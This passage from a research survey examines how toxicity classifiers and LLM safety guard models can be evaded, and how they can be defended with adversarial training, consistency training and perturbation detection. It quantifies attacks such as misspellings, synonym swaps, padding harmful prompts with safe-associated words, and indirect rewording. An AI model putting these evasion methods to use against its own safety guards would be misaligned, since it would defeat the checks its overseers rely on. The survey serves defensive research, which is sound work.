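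Even those rates are weak evidence about evasion in half of the experiments. One of the two datasets had 7,400 Wikipedia comments, of which only 583 were toxic. The attack on BERT succeeded on 5,026 of the 7,400, so at least 88% of its successes made a harmless comment look toxic. In one printed example, changing "USA" to "us" in a complaint about immigration rules had this effect. The other dataset was about half toxic, and there the attack succeeded on 69% of texts against BERT and 61% against RoBERTa. These rates are more relevant, but they still combine attacks that made toxic text look harmless with attacks that did the reverse.

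### Do guards still depend on particular words?

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, tested whether guard models with 7 to 8 billion parameters also rely on telling words. They first looked for words in the training data that go with one label more often than chance would predict, using a measure called local mutual information. For a word *w* and a label *y*, it is

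LMI(*w*, *y*) = *p*(*w*, *y*) × log(*p*(*y*|*w*) ÷ *p*(*y*)).

The first factor is how often the word and the label occur together, and the second is how much the word raises the probability of the label. Suppose half of all prompts are safe. A word that makes up 4% of the data and comes from a safe prompt three-quarters of the time scores 0.03 × log(1.5), or about 0.012. A word that makes up 0.1% of the data but always comes from a safe prompt scores about 0.0007. The measure therefore favours common words that are moderately informative over rare words that appear with only one label.

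In WildGuard's training data, safe and harmful prompts differed in some ways that have little to do with harm. The five strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark and the words "I", "What", "How" and "can". Safe prompts tended to be questions, while harmful ones tended to be commands such as "write" or "create".

Tasawong and colleagues then tested WildGuard and another guard, NemoGuard, for both false alarms and missed harmful prompts. They strung together random words associated with harmful prompts to make nonsense that contained no request. Both guards flagged more of these strings as they got longer. The researchers also added words associated with safe prompts to 683 harmful ones. The number missed rose gradually to 20 (about 3%) for WildGuard and 135 (about 20%) for NemoGuard. The guards' ordinary miss rates on that benchmark suggest they would have missed roughly 5 (about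 1%) and 40 (about 6%) without the added words.

This is direct evidence that irrelevant words can help an unsafe prompt pass, which the reports of false alarms on alarming words could not provide. Spammers used the same trick, and ROCKET applied it to abusive tweets. But the effect on WildGuard was small, and most harmful prompts stayed flagged in both cases. Guards of this size evidently use much more than a few keywords.

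Removing the keywords' influence didn't help much either. Tasawong and colleagues shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps the keywords. They ran WildGuard on the shuffled version and subtracted part of that output from the output for the real prompt. At full strength, the correction for harmful keywords raised the share of flags that were correct from 69.2% to 75.0%, but lowered the share of harmful prompts caught from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for safe keywords had the opposite effect on both measures. The keywords cause some errors, but they also carry information that helps the guard classify prompts correctly.

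*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* reports a similar pattern in another kind of defence. Language models trained to resist instructions hidden in their input rejected harmless content much more often when it came late in a prompt.

### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

A guard could also do well on a test because the test prompts were in its training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The other guards' scores fell too, in one case by only 6.5 points.

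Young suggests that the guards may have been trained on the public prompts (contamination), but acknowledges that the experiment can't prove it. There are at least two other explanations. Many of the new prompts put a request in a business or research setting, while the public ones are often openly harmful. Some of the new prompts may also be mislabeled. One printed example is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?", which many people would consider a reasonable question.

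The mix of prompts also matters, because the public set includes hundreds of harmless conversations and the new set has only ten harmless prompts. Young's totals allow only approximate estimates of this effect, because the prompt counts listed for each source add up to 1,545, not 1,445. On harmful prompts alone, Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the public ones and around a third of the new ones, so its gap is real. Llama Guard 3 8B caught about 22% of the public ones and between 19% and 27% of the new ones. Its reported gap of 26 points comes almost entirely from the harmless conversations, nearly all of which it correctly passed.

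Young's study includes no typos or synonym swaps, but it affects how to interpret the tests that do. Bassani and Sanchez took their unsafe prompts from a public collection, *SimpleSafetyTests*. If some guards had trained on those prompts, their miss rates of 1% to 3% on the unedited versions would be misleadingly low, and part of the apparent damage from typos would be the loss of the advantage that training gave them.

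David and colleagues' probe shows how large such an advantage can be even without memorised test prompts. It and four other probe designs classified over 99% of messages correctly when the test messages came from the same datasets as the training data. Accuracy fell to between 77% and 81% when the researchers left a whole dataset out of training and tested on it, before adding any typos.

### The shortage of tests on small encoders

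Most of this evidence comes from models larger than a small safety classifier. The smallest guard that Bassani and Sanchez tested has 1.5 billion parameters, and those in Tasawong and colleagues' study have at least 7 billion. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), which tests how disguised Chinese characters affect moderation, covers 12 large general-purpose models. Jeon and colleagues write that no earlier work had systematically compared how well modern encoders and larger language models judge the safety of adversarial prompts.

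Size doesn't have a consistent effect in these studies, so a small encoder won't necessarily do worse than a large guard. Llama Guard 3's 1-billion-parameter version did worse than a large guard on typos, but in Young's tests it was more accurate than the larger Llama Guard 3.

The few direct results suggest that small encoders are also vulnerable to misspellings. Górski and colleagues built a Polish safety classifier with 124 million parameters and trained it on text with typos, missing accents and look-alike characters. Disguised text still changed many of its verdicts. Cleaning the text before classification prevented about two-thirds of those changes and raised the average F1 score across its five categories by 6.9 points. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) reported in *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* that early attack tools also succeeded against small detectors that companies have deployed.

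The research lacks a test that runs the same edits, on both unsafe and safe prompts, against several current encoders and larger guards, then checks whether a chat model can still interpret the edited prompts. Without one, it is hard to say whether replacing a large guard with an encoder makes evasion easier, and by how much.

### Which edits carry over best

The evidence is strongest for misspellings. They caused errors in guard models of several families, a probe, commercial moderation services and at least one small encoder. Several of these tests used random typos and no queries, so misspellings can work even when the attacker can't see the detector's output. The effect ranges from a few per cent of unsafe prompts with a single set of typos to about 70% when the attacker has the detector's scores.

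*RTD-Guard* (2026), by contrast, treats word swaps as the main practical threat, on the grounds that spelling checkers often remove character edits easily. That is a fair point about systems that clean their input, and Górski and colleagues' results partly support it. But the guards in these tests had not learned to ignore character edits, even if those edits are easy to repair.

Synonym swaps come second, although their success rates are higher. In Becker and colleagues' table, they beat misspellings against hate-speech detectors in every comparison except a tie on Perspective between TextBugger and the restricted TextFooler. However, these attacks usually needed the detector's scores and hundreds of queries, and people checked only a few dozen of the edited texts. Hate speech may also depend on particular words more than other unsafe requests do. There is little comparable evidence for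 the guards that screen chat prompts.

Adding harmless words ranks third. It clearly affects some guards, but the measured effect is slight to moderate, and the measurements cover only two models, both much larger than a typical encoder.

If an operator corrects spelling and converts look-alike characters before classification, word swaps and padding would probably become the larger risk.

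## Does rewording a text change a classifier's verdict?

Spelling correction and character conversion do nothing against an evader who rewrites a whole sentence in ordinary words. For example, "The food was wonderful and I'd happily go back" and "I can't wait to return, because every dish was superb" mean much the same, but they share few words and neither contains a misspelling.

TextFooler and similar attacks choose from a list of replacements for each word, so a defender can describe every edit the attack might make. A paraphrase can split a sentence, reorder its clauses or change its length, and no list covers all the ways to do that. Checking whether a paraphrase has kept the meaning is also harder, because a researcher can't compare the old and new words pair by pair. The sceptics complained that many word swaps changed what the text said, and that complaint matters at least as much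 for paraphrases.

### Two early methods

In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) built a system that rewrites a sentence to fit a chosen grammatical structure. They trained it on more than 50 million pairs of English sentences. One sentence in each pair came from a collection of English sentences matched with Czech translations, and the other was a machine translation of the Czech version. A program called a parser labelled both with their grammatical structure.

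The user picks a template, such as a subordinate clause followed by a subject and a verb phrase. One neural network expands the template into a complete structure, and another writes a sentence to fit it. With that template, "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" became "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief".

To attack LSTM classifiers, Iyyer and colleagues rewrote each text with ten randomly chosen templates and discarded versions that differed too much from the original. They counted a text as broken if the classifier had labelled the original correctly but mislabelled at least one new version. For comparison, they translated the texts into Czech and back. Crowd workers labelled 100 of the misclassified versions from each method.

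| Task | Method | Texts broken | Misclassified versions that kept the correct label | Texts broken after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Chosen structure | 41.8% | 77.1% | 31.4% |
| | Translation and back | 20.2% | 68.1% | 20.0% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Chosen structure | 33.8% | 77.7% | 19.8% |
| | Translation and back | 20.4% | 81.0% | 11.2% |

Some of the failures are easy to explain. For example, one rewording changed "The characters are interesting and often very creatively constructed from figure to backstory" to "the characters are interesting, and they are often built from memory to backstory", dropping "very creatively", which was half of the praise. Discounting the film-review result by the share of versions that lost their correct label lowers it from 41.8% to about 32%.

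The paraphrase attack's success rate was far below TextFooler's 87% against BERT on short film reviews. But TextFooler used the classifier's scores to choose each edit, whereas the paraphrase attack used no feedback and made at most ten attempts per text. Hiding the scores would therefore not have made the paraphrase attack less successful.

For the last column, Iyyer and colleagues added paraphrases of the training texts, with the original labels, to the training data. This made the classifiers harder to break and barely changed their accuracy on ordinary texts. But the test used the same templates as the training, so the gain might be smaller for other sentence structures.

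Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for simple rewriting rules that cause errors in many different texts. They made paraphrases by translating sentences into Portuguese and French and back. To estimate whether a paraphrase *x*′ had kept the meaning of the original *x*, they used the translation system's own probabilities:

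*S*(*x*, *x*′) = min(1, *P*(*x*′|*x*) ÷ *P*(*x*|*x*)).

*P*(*x*|*x*) is the probability of getting the original sentence back. Dividing by it makes the scores comparable between sentences with many good paraphrases and those with few. The cut-off of 0.0008 came from crowd workers' ratings.

When a paraphrase changed the classifier's label, the program turned the words that differed into a candidate rule, such as replacing "movie" with "film". It kept rules that preserved the meaning at least 90% of the time by this measure, then picked a small set that caused errors in as many texts as possible.

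The target for film reviews was fastText, a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Changing "Excellent film" to "Excellent movie" was enough to turn a favourable label into an unfavourable one. The individual rules that Ribeiro and colleagues list flipped only 1% to 4% of correct predictions, with "is" to "was" the most damaging. But sets of up to ten rules flipped 10.9%. When 26 people with graduate-level training in machine learning or language processing wrote their own rules, they managed 3.3%. (The same people had first thrown out any generated rules that they thought changed the meaning.)

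One-off paraphrases worked on more texts. In a test on 100 film-review sentences, the program's best paraphrase fooled the classifier and, according to crowd workers, kept the meaning in 26% of comparisons. The rate rose to 33% when a person chose from the program's top five paraphrases.

The rules are more useful for finding bugs than for evasion. Most change only a word or two, and a rule that works on 4% of texts won't help much with a particular message. The bugs they expose are also fairly easy to fix. After Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier on rewritten texts, the error rate under 16 of the rules fell from 12.6% to 3.4%, but this test, too, used the same rules as the training.

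### Six guard models and reworded responses

Neither early study tested BERT or a guard model. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six guard models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and reworded a chat model's responses instead of users' prompts. Qwen 1.5, a language model with 4 billion parameters, answered prompts from a toxicity dataset. It then paraphrased each response several times and rejected the paraphrases that it judged to have changed the meaning.

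Scores in this study run from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), and a response scoring below 0.5 counts as unsafe. One guard gave the polite refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98, but it gave another polite refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", a score of 0.41 and so labelled it unsafe.

The *label-flip rate* is the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase gets a different label from the original. Pinneri and Louizos measured it before and after training the guards to be more consistent.

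| Guard model | Average of three score bands | Originals labelled unsafe | Originals labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 51% → 18% | 79% → 37% | 1.3% → 2.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 45% → 25% | 59% → 50% | 0.5% → 1.6% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28% → 15% | 67% → 47% | 4.3% → 3.6% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 28% → 9% | 80% → 65% | 1.5% → 2.3% |
| Shield Gemma 2B | 35% → 6.5% | 64% → 34% | 0.8% → 3.6% |
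| Shield Gemma 9B | 30% → 16% | 59% → 36% | 1.1% → 1.8% |

The main result is in the first column, where the average falls from between 28% and 51% to between 6.5% and 25%. Pinneri and Louizos sorted the responses into three bands by the original's score: confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, and confidently safe (0.75 or more). They then averaged the three bands' rates with equal weight, so the average is not the share of all responses whose verdict changed after rewording. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the three rates were 50%, 83% and 0.25%.

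Nearly all the responses seem to have been in the safe band. One guard's flip rate there was 0.06%, which requires at least 1,500 responses. The rates in the unsafe band look like fractions of much smaller numbers. For example, 60% could be 3 in 5, and 35.7% could be 5 in 14. So probably a few per cent of all responses flipped, and the rates for the unsafe band are very uncertain.

The average can also fall without any verdict changing, which is a worse problem. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, moves overconfident scores closer to 0.5 but never across it. It cut Shield Gemma 2B's average from 35% to 1% without changing a single label, because it moved responses from one band to another. Pinneri and Louizos explain this effect, and the last two columns of the table show their rates split at 0.5, which are a much better guide.

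By that split, rewording flipped 59% to 80% of the responses that the guards had first labelled unsafe. Flips in this direction would help an evader, but a flip isn't always a new error. Llama Guard 3 8B scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.90. Neither is unsafe out of context, so the paraphrase probably corrected a false alarm. When nearly all responses are safe, false alarms can easily make up a large part of the few that a guard flags.

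The rate also rises with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase had an independent 10% chance of flipping the label, a response with ten paraphrases would have a 65% chance of at least one flip (1 − 0.9^10). This rate is the right measure for an evader who can keep trying, but it overstates how often a single rewording flips the guard's label.

### Training a guard to ignore the wording

The training needs no human labels. It gives the guard *n* versions of a response, with scores *p*_1 to *p*_n, and adjusts the guard to reduce

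*L* = (1 ÷ *n*) × Σ_i |*p*_i − *p̂*|,

where *p̂* is a single target score for the whole set. This is called a consistency loss, and it reaches zero only when every version gets the target score.

The mean of the scores is the obvious target, but a few very high scores can pull it to the safe side of 0.5 even when most versions score as unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos therefore set the target according to the skew of the scores, meaning whether they trail off further on the high side or the low side. They convert each score to log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), and compute Bowley's skewness from the quartiles:

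*B* = (*Q*_3 + *Q*_1 − 2 × median) ÷ (*Q*_3 − *Q*_1).

The target is the 25th percentile if *B* is clearly positive, meaning that a few versions score much higher than the rest. It is the 75th percentile if *B* is clearly negative, and the 40th, slightly towards "unsafe", if the scores are roughly symmetrical.

Suppose five versions of a response score 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. Their log-odds are −1.39, −0.85, −0.41, 2.20 and 2.94, and the quartiles are the second, third and fourth values. *B* is therefore (2.20 − 0.85 + 0.82) ÷ (2.20 + 0.85), or about 0.71, and the target is the 25th percentile, 0.30. The loss is (0.10 + 0 + 0.10 + 0.60 + 0.65) ÷ 5 = 0.29, mostly from the two high scores. Training would lower those scores until the guard labelled all five versions unsafe. Using the mean, 0.55, as the target would have pushed all five towards "safe".

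This rule isn't always conservative, although Pinneri and Louizos describe it that way. For the mirror-image scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, the mean is 0.45, on the unsafe side, but the rule sets the target at 0.70, on the safe side. In both cases the target follows the majority of the guard's existing scores, so if the guard was wrong about most versions, training makes it wrong about all of them. After training, Llama Guard 3 8B scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.12 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.44, so it now labelled both unsafe, which is more consistent but probably worse.

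Overall, though, the training seems to have helped. Flips from "unsafe" to "safe" became less common for all six guards. Accuracy on a separate set of responses with human labels rose by one to three percentage points for five guards and hardly changed for the sixth, so they hadn't just learned to give every text the same label. Using the mean as the target did have roughly that effect. It left some guards with no responses at all in the confidently unsafe band, and accuracy fell. (Shield Gemma was right less than half the time both before and after training, so its improved consistency is not worth much.)

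For five of the six guards, responses first labelled safe flipped more often after training than before. The rates stayed below 4%, but safe responses are so common that the total number of flips may have risen for some guards.

The same thing happened with styles that were not in the training data (legalese, pirate talk, melodrama and Shakespearean English). Flips became rarer in the confidently unsafe band for every guard, but more common in the confidently safe band for three. For Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, the flip rate in that band rose from 19% to 27%. This training could therefore cause more false alarms on harmless text in an unusual style.

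The quality of the paraphrases is also a concern, because the same small model wrote and checked them. Pinneri and Louizos tested the model's judgement on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. At its basic setting, only 64% of the pairs it accepted had been rated very similar. A stricter setting raised this to 92% but also rejected more than nine in ten true paraphrases. Some of the flips were therefore probably reasonable reactions to a change in meaning, such as the difference between "anyone" and "unauthorized".

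Hand-written paraphrases avoid this objection. Pinneri and Louizos compared 19 ways of declining to answer with a standard refusal, across many conversations. Llama Guard 3 8B gave each an average score above 0.95, but 12 of them scored more than 0.9 away from the standard refusal in at least one conversation. Wording alone can evidently change the score by a large amount, though not often.

The paraphrases in this study were ordinary rewordings, not attempts to fool the guards. An evader who kept only the versions that passed would presumably get past the guards more often. Pinneri and Louizos did not test whether their training works against that kind of search.

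### What language models changed

In 2018, Iyyer and colleagues needed specially built networks and tens of millions of sentence pairs to produce paraphrases, and nearly a fifth of the results were not paraphrases. Now a general-purpose language model can reword a text on request, and the one in Pinneri and Louizos's study was small enough to run on a single graphics card. An evader can therefore produce fluent rewordings with almost no effort, but it is still hard to find out which of them will get past the classifier.

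For *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) had language models rewrite 647 unsafe requests at three levels of directness. Other models and people confirmed that the intent stayed the same. All four text guards flagged fewer requests as the wording became less direct. The veiled wording in Bassani and Sanchez's tests is a similar change. These flag rates don't show whether the protected model still gives a useful answer to a reworded prompt.

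Other tests found much smaller effects. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) studied 19 guards that check each action an AI agent is about to take. They reworded the user's request in six ways in English and, as a control, changed only the spacing. Averaged over the six rewordings, each general-purpose guard's rate of changed verdicts was at most 1.4 percentage points higher than in the control.

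This is weak evidence that guards can handle rewording, because the guards were not judging the request. The proposed action and the record of earlier steps stayed the same, and the most accurate guard gave the same verdicts when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request. Their control, which changed only the spacing, is still useful. One guard changed 12.7% of its verdicts in that test, and without the comparison a researcher could easily blame the wording for changes that would have happened anyway.

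The one result here from a small encoder also favours the classifier. Creanga and Dinu had a language model rewrite AI-written texts three times to make them sound more human, and their RoBERTa detector still caught 95%. The rewriting had made the vocabulary more varied, which the detector seems to treat as a sign of AI writing. But the rewritten texts were still AI-written, so the rewriting may have added more of what the detector was trained to find. Rewording an unsafe request doesn't add new signs of danger. None of these studies gave reworded unsafe prompts to a small encoder, so the size of the risk for that kind of classifier is largely a guess.

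Defenders can use the same rewording to make training data, but they need to reword harmless texts as well as unsafe ones. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on unsafe requests at all three levels of directness. It then caught 98% of new, indirectly worded unsafe requests that a chat model would have answered, up from 24%. But it also began to flag 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording, because it had seen that style only in requests labeled unsafe. Rewording the harmless training requests in the same way cut those false alarms to 1.1%, and the guard still caught 89% of the unsafe requests.

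The opposite mistake did more damage. Karne trained another version on the unsafe requests in their original wording, together with harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. It caught only 4%, apparently because it had learned that indirect wording means "safe". A guard can use any style as a shortcut if it appears under only one label. The training data in *HaloGuard 1.0* includes alarming words under both labels to prevent this.

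Generated paraphrases may also differ from how people actually reword things. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues warn about this and propose basing paraphrases on real users' behaviour and checking the quality of each one.

An operator can also use paraphrases to adjust the threshold without retraining the guard. Punjabi's *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* found that five guards at their default thresholds flagged 5–92% of paraphrases of harmless prompts. The prompts came from collections designed to provoke false alarms, so these rates would be lower on ordinary traffic. Setting a separate threshold for each prompt brought these rates to 11–23%. But the share of jailbreak prompts (attempts to get round a chat model's safety training) that the guards detected fell from 36–100% to 10–42%, a larger drop than most operators could accept.

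## Does adversarial training protect against attacks it was not trained on?

Adversarial training means training a classifier on attacked examples with their correct labels. The main doubt about it is that a real evader may use a method the defender never considered. Iyyer and colleagues and Ribeiro and colleagues tested their retrained classifiers only on the kinds of rewording used in training.

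Some results suggest that adversarial training can protect against unfamiliar attacks. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) trained BERT on A2T, their own word-swap attack. They then tested it on long film reviews that other attacks had edited to fool an ordinary BERT. It correctly labelled 94% of the reviews edited by TextFooler, 89% of those edited by PWWS and 78% of those edited by BAE, although it had not trained on any of these attacks. Its accuracy on unedited reviews rose from 94.0% to 94.5%.

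Mein, Hartman and Morris (2020) had similar success in *FireBERT*. They trained BERT on reviews in which a program had replaced important words with similar ones. An ordinary BERT mislabelled nearly all of the reviews that TextFooler had edited to fool it, but the newly trained one labelled 87% of them correctly.

### Old attacked texts and new attacks

In both tests, TextFooler edited the reviews to fool one particular classifier before the defender began work on a new one, and nobody adjusted the reviews to fool the new classifier.

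As a check, Mein and colleagues trained another BERT on ordinary reviews, with no defence, and it labelled 83% of the same edited reviews correctly. Most of the apparent protection therefore came from using a different copy of BERT. Adversarial training did help on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the undefended copy got 50% of the edited texts right and the defended one got 80%.

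A better test is to run the attack again on the newly trained classifier. Yoo and Qi did both kinds of test.

| Texts | Attack | Old attacked texts that the trained BERT got right | New attack's success, ordinary BERT | New attack's success, trained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | TextFooler | 94.0% | 85.0% | 66.0% |
| | PWWS | 89.1% | 87.5% | 70.9% |
| Short film reviews | TextFooler | 57.6% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
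| | PWWS | 47.8% | 82.1% | 80.4% |
| Yelp reviews | TextFooler | 87.2% | 55.9% | 57.9% |
| | PWWS | 83.2% | 67.9% | 65.4% |

On Yelp reviews, the adversarially trained BERT resisted 87% of the texts from an earlier TextFooler attack, but a new TextFooler attack succeeded slightly more often than it did against ordinary BERT. The best result was on long film reviews, where a new attack still succeeded two times in three. Across four datasets and two models, BERT and RoBERTa, A2T training typically cut the success rates of TextFooler, PWWS and BAE by only about 5%. It worked much better against an attack that takes its replacement words from HowNet, cutting that attack's success rate against BERT on long reviews from 44% to 17%. This surprised Yoo and Qi because A2T takes its replacements from a different source.

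Mein and colleagues found the same gap. When TextFooler attacked their adversarially trained BERT directly on the sentence-pair task, accuracy fell to 32%. That is better than the 13% for ordinary BERT, but far below the 80% the trained model scored on old attacked texts.

Training on examples from the A2T attack worked best against A2T itself, lowering its success rate on long film reviews from 43% to 13%. Training on ordinary paraphrases, made by translating reviews into German and back, lowered it to 33%. So some of the benefit comes from more varied wording in the training data, but most of it seems to come from including the attack's own examples.

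These tests slightly understate how well the defence works, because some of TextFooler's edits change a review's meaning. This could explain part of the remaining attack success rate, but not why adversarial training helps so much more against one attack than another.

### Why the training is expensive

In principle, adversarial training looks for the parameters θ that solve

min_θ E_(*x*,*y*) [ max_{*x*′ ∈ *S*(*x*)} *L*(*f*_θ(*x*′), *y*) ].

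Here *x* is a training text, *y* is its correct label, and *S*(*x*) is the set of edited versions that an attacker might produce. *L* is the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier *f*_θ is. In the inner "max", the attacker looks for the edit that gives the highest loss. In the outer "min", the defender adjusts the classifier to minimize the average (E) of these worst-case losses.

The two problems depend on each other because each adjustment to the classifier may change which edit harms it most. If a defender attacks the training texts once and keeps reusing the results, the classifier is trained against attacks on an earlier version of itself. The inner search therefore has to continue throughout training.

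For images, this search takes fairly little computation, because a pixel can change by a tiny amount and gradients show which way to change it. A word can only be replaced with another word, so the defender has to search through possible edits as an attacker does, often with hundreds of queries per text. In Yoo and Qi's tests, TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 film reviews. At that speed, one pass through their 20,000 training reviews would take four days.

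One solution is a cheaper attack. A2T resembles TextFooler, but it ranks all the words with one forward and one backward run of the classifier. The importance of a word is the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient for its vector, so A2T doesn't need to delete each word in turn. It also checks sentence similarity with a smaller neural network. These changes cut the time for 1,000 reviews to 5,988 seconds. Yoo and Qi saved more time by generating only enough attacked texts to equal 20% of the training set in each pass, and found that a higher share didn't necessarily make BERT more robust. (Hauser and colleagues' random swaps avoid running an attack at all.)

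The attack's replacement words also affect what the classifier learns. A second version of A2T uses BERT to generate the replacements. Training on this version lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs from 90.3% to 87.9%, whereas training on the normal version barely changed it. BERT tends to generate words that fit the sentence but change its meaning, so some of the attacked texts probably had the wrong labels.

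### Changing the vectors instead of the words

The other solution is to skip the words and attack the vectors that represent them, which can change by tiny amounts. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, add a change δ to the vectors *X* of a text and look for the δ that raises the loss most, while keeping its overall size below a limit ε. The search takes several steps of the form

δ_(t+1) = δ_t + α × *g*_t ÷ ‖*g*_t‖,

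where *g*_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, and α is the length of the step. If δ grows beyond ε, the method shrinks it back to the limit.

A search of *K* steps needs *K* forward and backward runs, while ordinary training needs one. Each backward run can also compute how to improve the classifier's parameters, with almost no extra work. FreeLB averages this information over all *K* steps before updating the classifier, so the classifier learns from *K* altered versions of each text instead of only the last. Zhu and colleagues aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not security, and raised BERT's average score on a standard set of language tests from 78.3 to 79.4.

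A limit on distance is a crude way to describe synonyms, though. A small region around the vector for "good" may leave out "decent", while a larger one may take in "bad". Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, instead search the region between a word's synonyms. Their method, ASCC, allows any mixture

*w*_1*v*_1 + *w*_2*v*_2 + … + *w*_T*v*_T,

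where *v*_1 to *v*_T are the vectors of the word and its synonyms, and the weights are never negative and add up to one. This region, called a convex hull, is the smallest one without gaps or dents that contains all the synonyms.

Most mixtures still don't match a real word. If the weights for "good", "fine" and "decent" are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the result is a point between the three. ASCC therefore penalises the entropy of the weights, −Σ *w*_j ln *w*_j, which is 0.80 for this mixture and 0 when one word has all the weight. The penalty pushes the search towards edits that an attacker could make. In one test, it raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 61.6% to 75.7%.

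*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) chooses the starting weights at random, then uses gradients to look for more damaging mixtures. It also includes synonyms of synonyms, because an attacker may already have replaced "good" with "decent" before the text arrives, and the classifier then needs to handle words close to "decent" as well. Removing this extension lowered accuracy under the strongest attack by 45 percentage points. In use, the classifier labels several random mixtures of each text and combines the answers.

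Both methods did well in their creators' tests. On film reviews, Zhou and colleagues raised an LSTM's accuracy under a genetic attack from 0% to 77.2%, while its accuracy on unedited reviews fell only from 89.8% to 88.2%. Dong and colleagues reached 79.0% against a genetic attack. But both groups trained their defences on the same synonym lists that the attackers used, and a real evader can use any word.

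Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, also call that assumption unrealistic. Instead of running the inner search, they calculate an upper limit on how strongly each output can respond to each input, and train the network to keep these limits small. They report gains of up to 8.8% over earlier defences, but they tested older and less common kinds of network, not encoders such as BERT.

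### The same attacks on every defence

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared these defences on BERT under the same attack rules. An attack could change at most 30% of the words in a news story and 10% in a film review, and could make at most 50 queries per word of text. It also had to keep sentence similarity at 0.84 or higher. The defences did not have the attackers' synonym list and used one made from different word vectors.

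| Defence | News: unedited | News: TextFooler | News: BERT-Attack | Reviews: unedited | Reviews: TextFooler | Reviews: BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Generated attacked texts | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 90.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
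| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

Every defence helped, but the two built around synonym lists lost much of their advantage without the attackers' list. When Li, Xu and colleagues gave them that list, BERT's accuracy on news under TextFooler rose from 28.7% to 44.9% with the Dirichlet method and from 28.2% to 39.0% with ASCC. In each case, more than half of the protection depended on knowing which words the attacker would use.

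FreeLB doesn't use a synonym list. Li, Xu and colleagues made FreeLB++ by removing FreeLB's limit, ε, on how far the vectors can move. Each step has length α, so *t* steps can move the vectors at most *t* × α, and the number of steps sets the limit instead. The usual ε of 0.01 seems to have been far too small to cover real synonyms. Removing it raised accuracy on news under TextFooler from 30.5% to 45.8%, and a simpler method without FreeLB's reuse of gradients improved from 21.8% to 45.2%. The wider search therefore mattered much more than the details of FreeLB.

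The comparison probably favours FreeLB++ a little, because Li, Xu and colleagues tested many values for its number of steps but took the other defences' settings from the original papers. Even with FreeLB++, TextFooler succeeded on 46% of the news stories and 51% of the film reviews that BERT had labelled correctly. An evader with access to the scores would find a classifier trained this way harder to fool, but would still succeed about half the time.

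### Detecting edited text

A defender could also leave the classifier as it is and try to recognise texts that someone has tampered with. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, rely on the fact that attacked texts tend to lie close to the classifier's decision boundary, where its behaviour is unstable. Their detector picks the 20 words that most affect the classifier's output and hides each in turn. It then measures how far the vector for the whole text moves:

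*s*_k = 1 − cos(*e*, *e*_k),

where *e* is the original vector and *e*_k is the vector with word *k* hidden. The average was about 0.028 for attacked texts and 0.014 for ordinary ones. A small neural network uses these values to decide whether a text has been attacked.

The detector was right 76% to 97% of the time across three datasets, two encoders and three attacks. Like adversarial training, it had difficulty with unfamiliar attacks, though only in some combinations. After training on TextFooler's word swaps, it recognised DeepWordBug's misspellings with an F1 score of 0.92. But after training on misspellings, it scored only 0.65 on BERT-Attack's word swaps. Half the test texts were attacked, so a detector that flagged everything would score about 0.67 by the usual F1 formula.

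False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem in practice. Suppose a detector catches 90% of edited messages and wrongly flags 10% of the others, and one message in 1,000 has been edited. Out of 100,000 messages, it would catch 90 of the 100 edited ones and flag 9,990 unedited ones. An operator could send the flagged messages to a larger guard, but couldn't reasonably block them all.

Tuck and Verma also tested only attacks that stop as soon as the label changes. An attacker who kept editing after that point might produce a more stable text that the detector would miss.

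### Does a larger model help?

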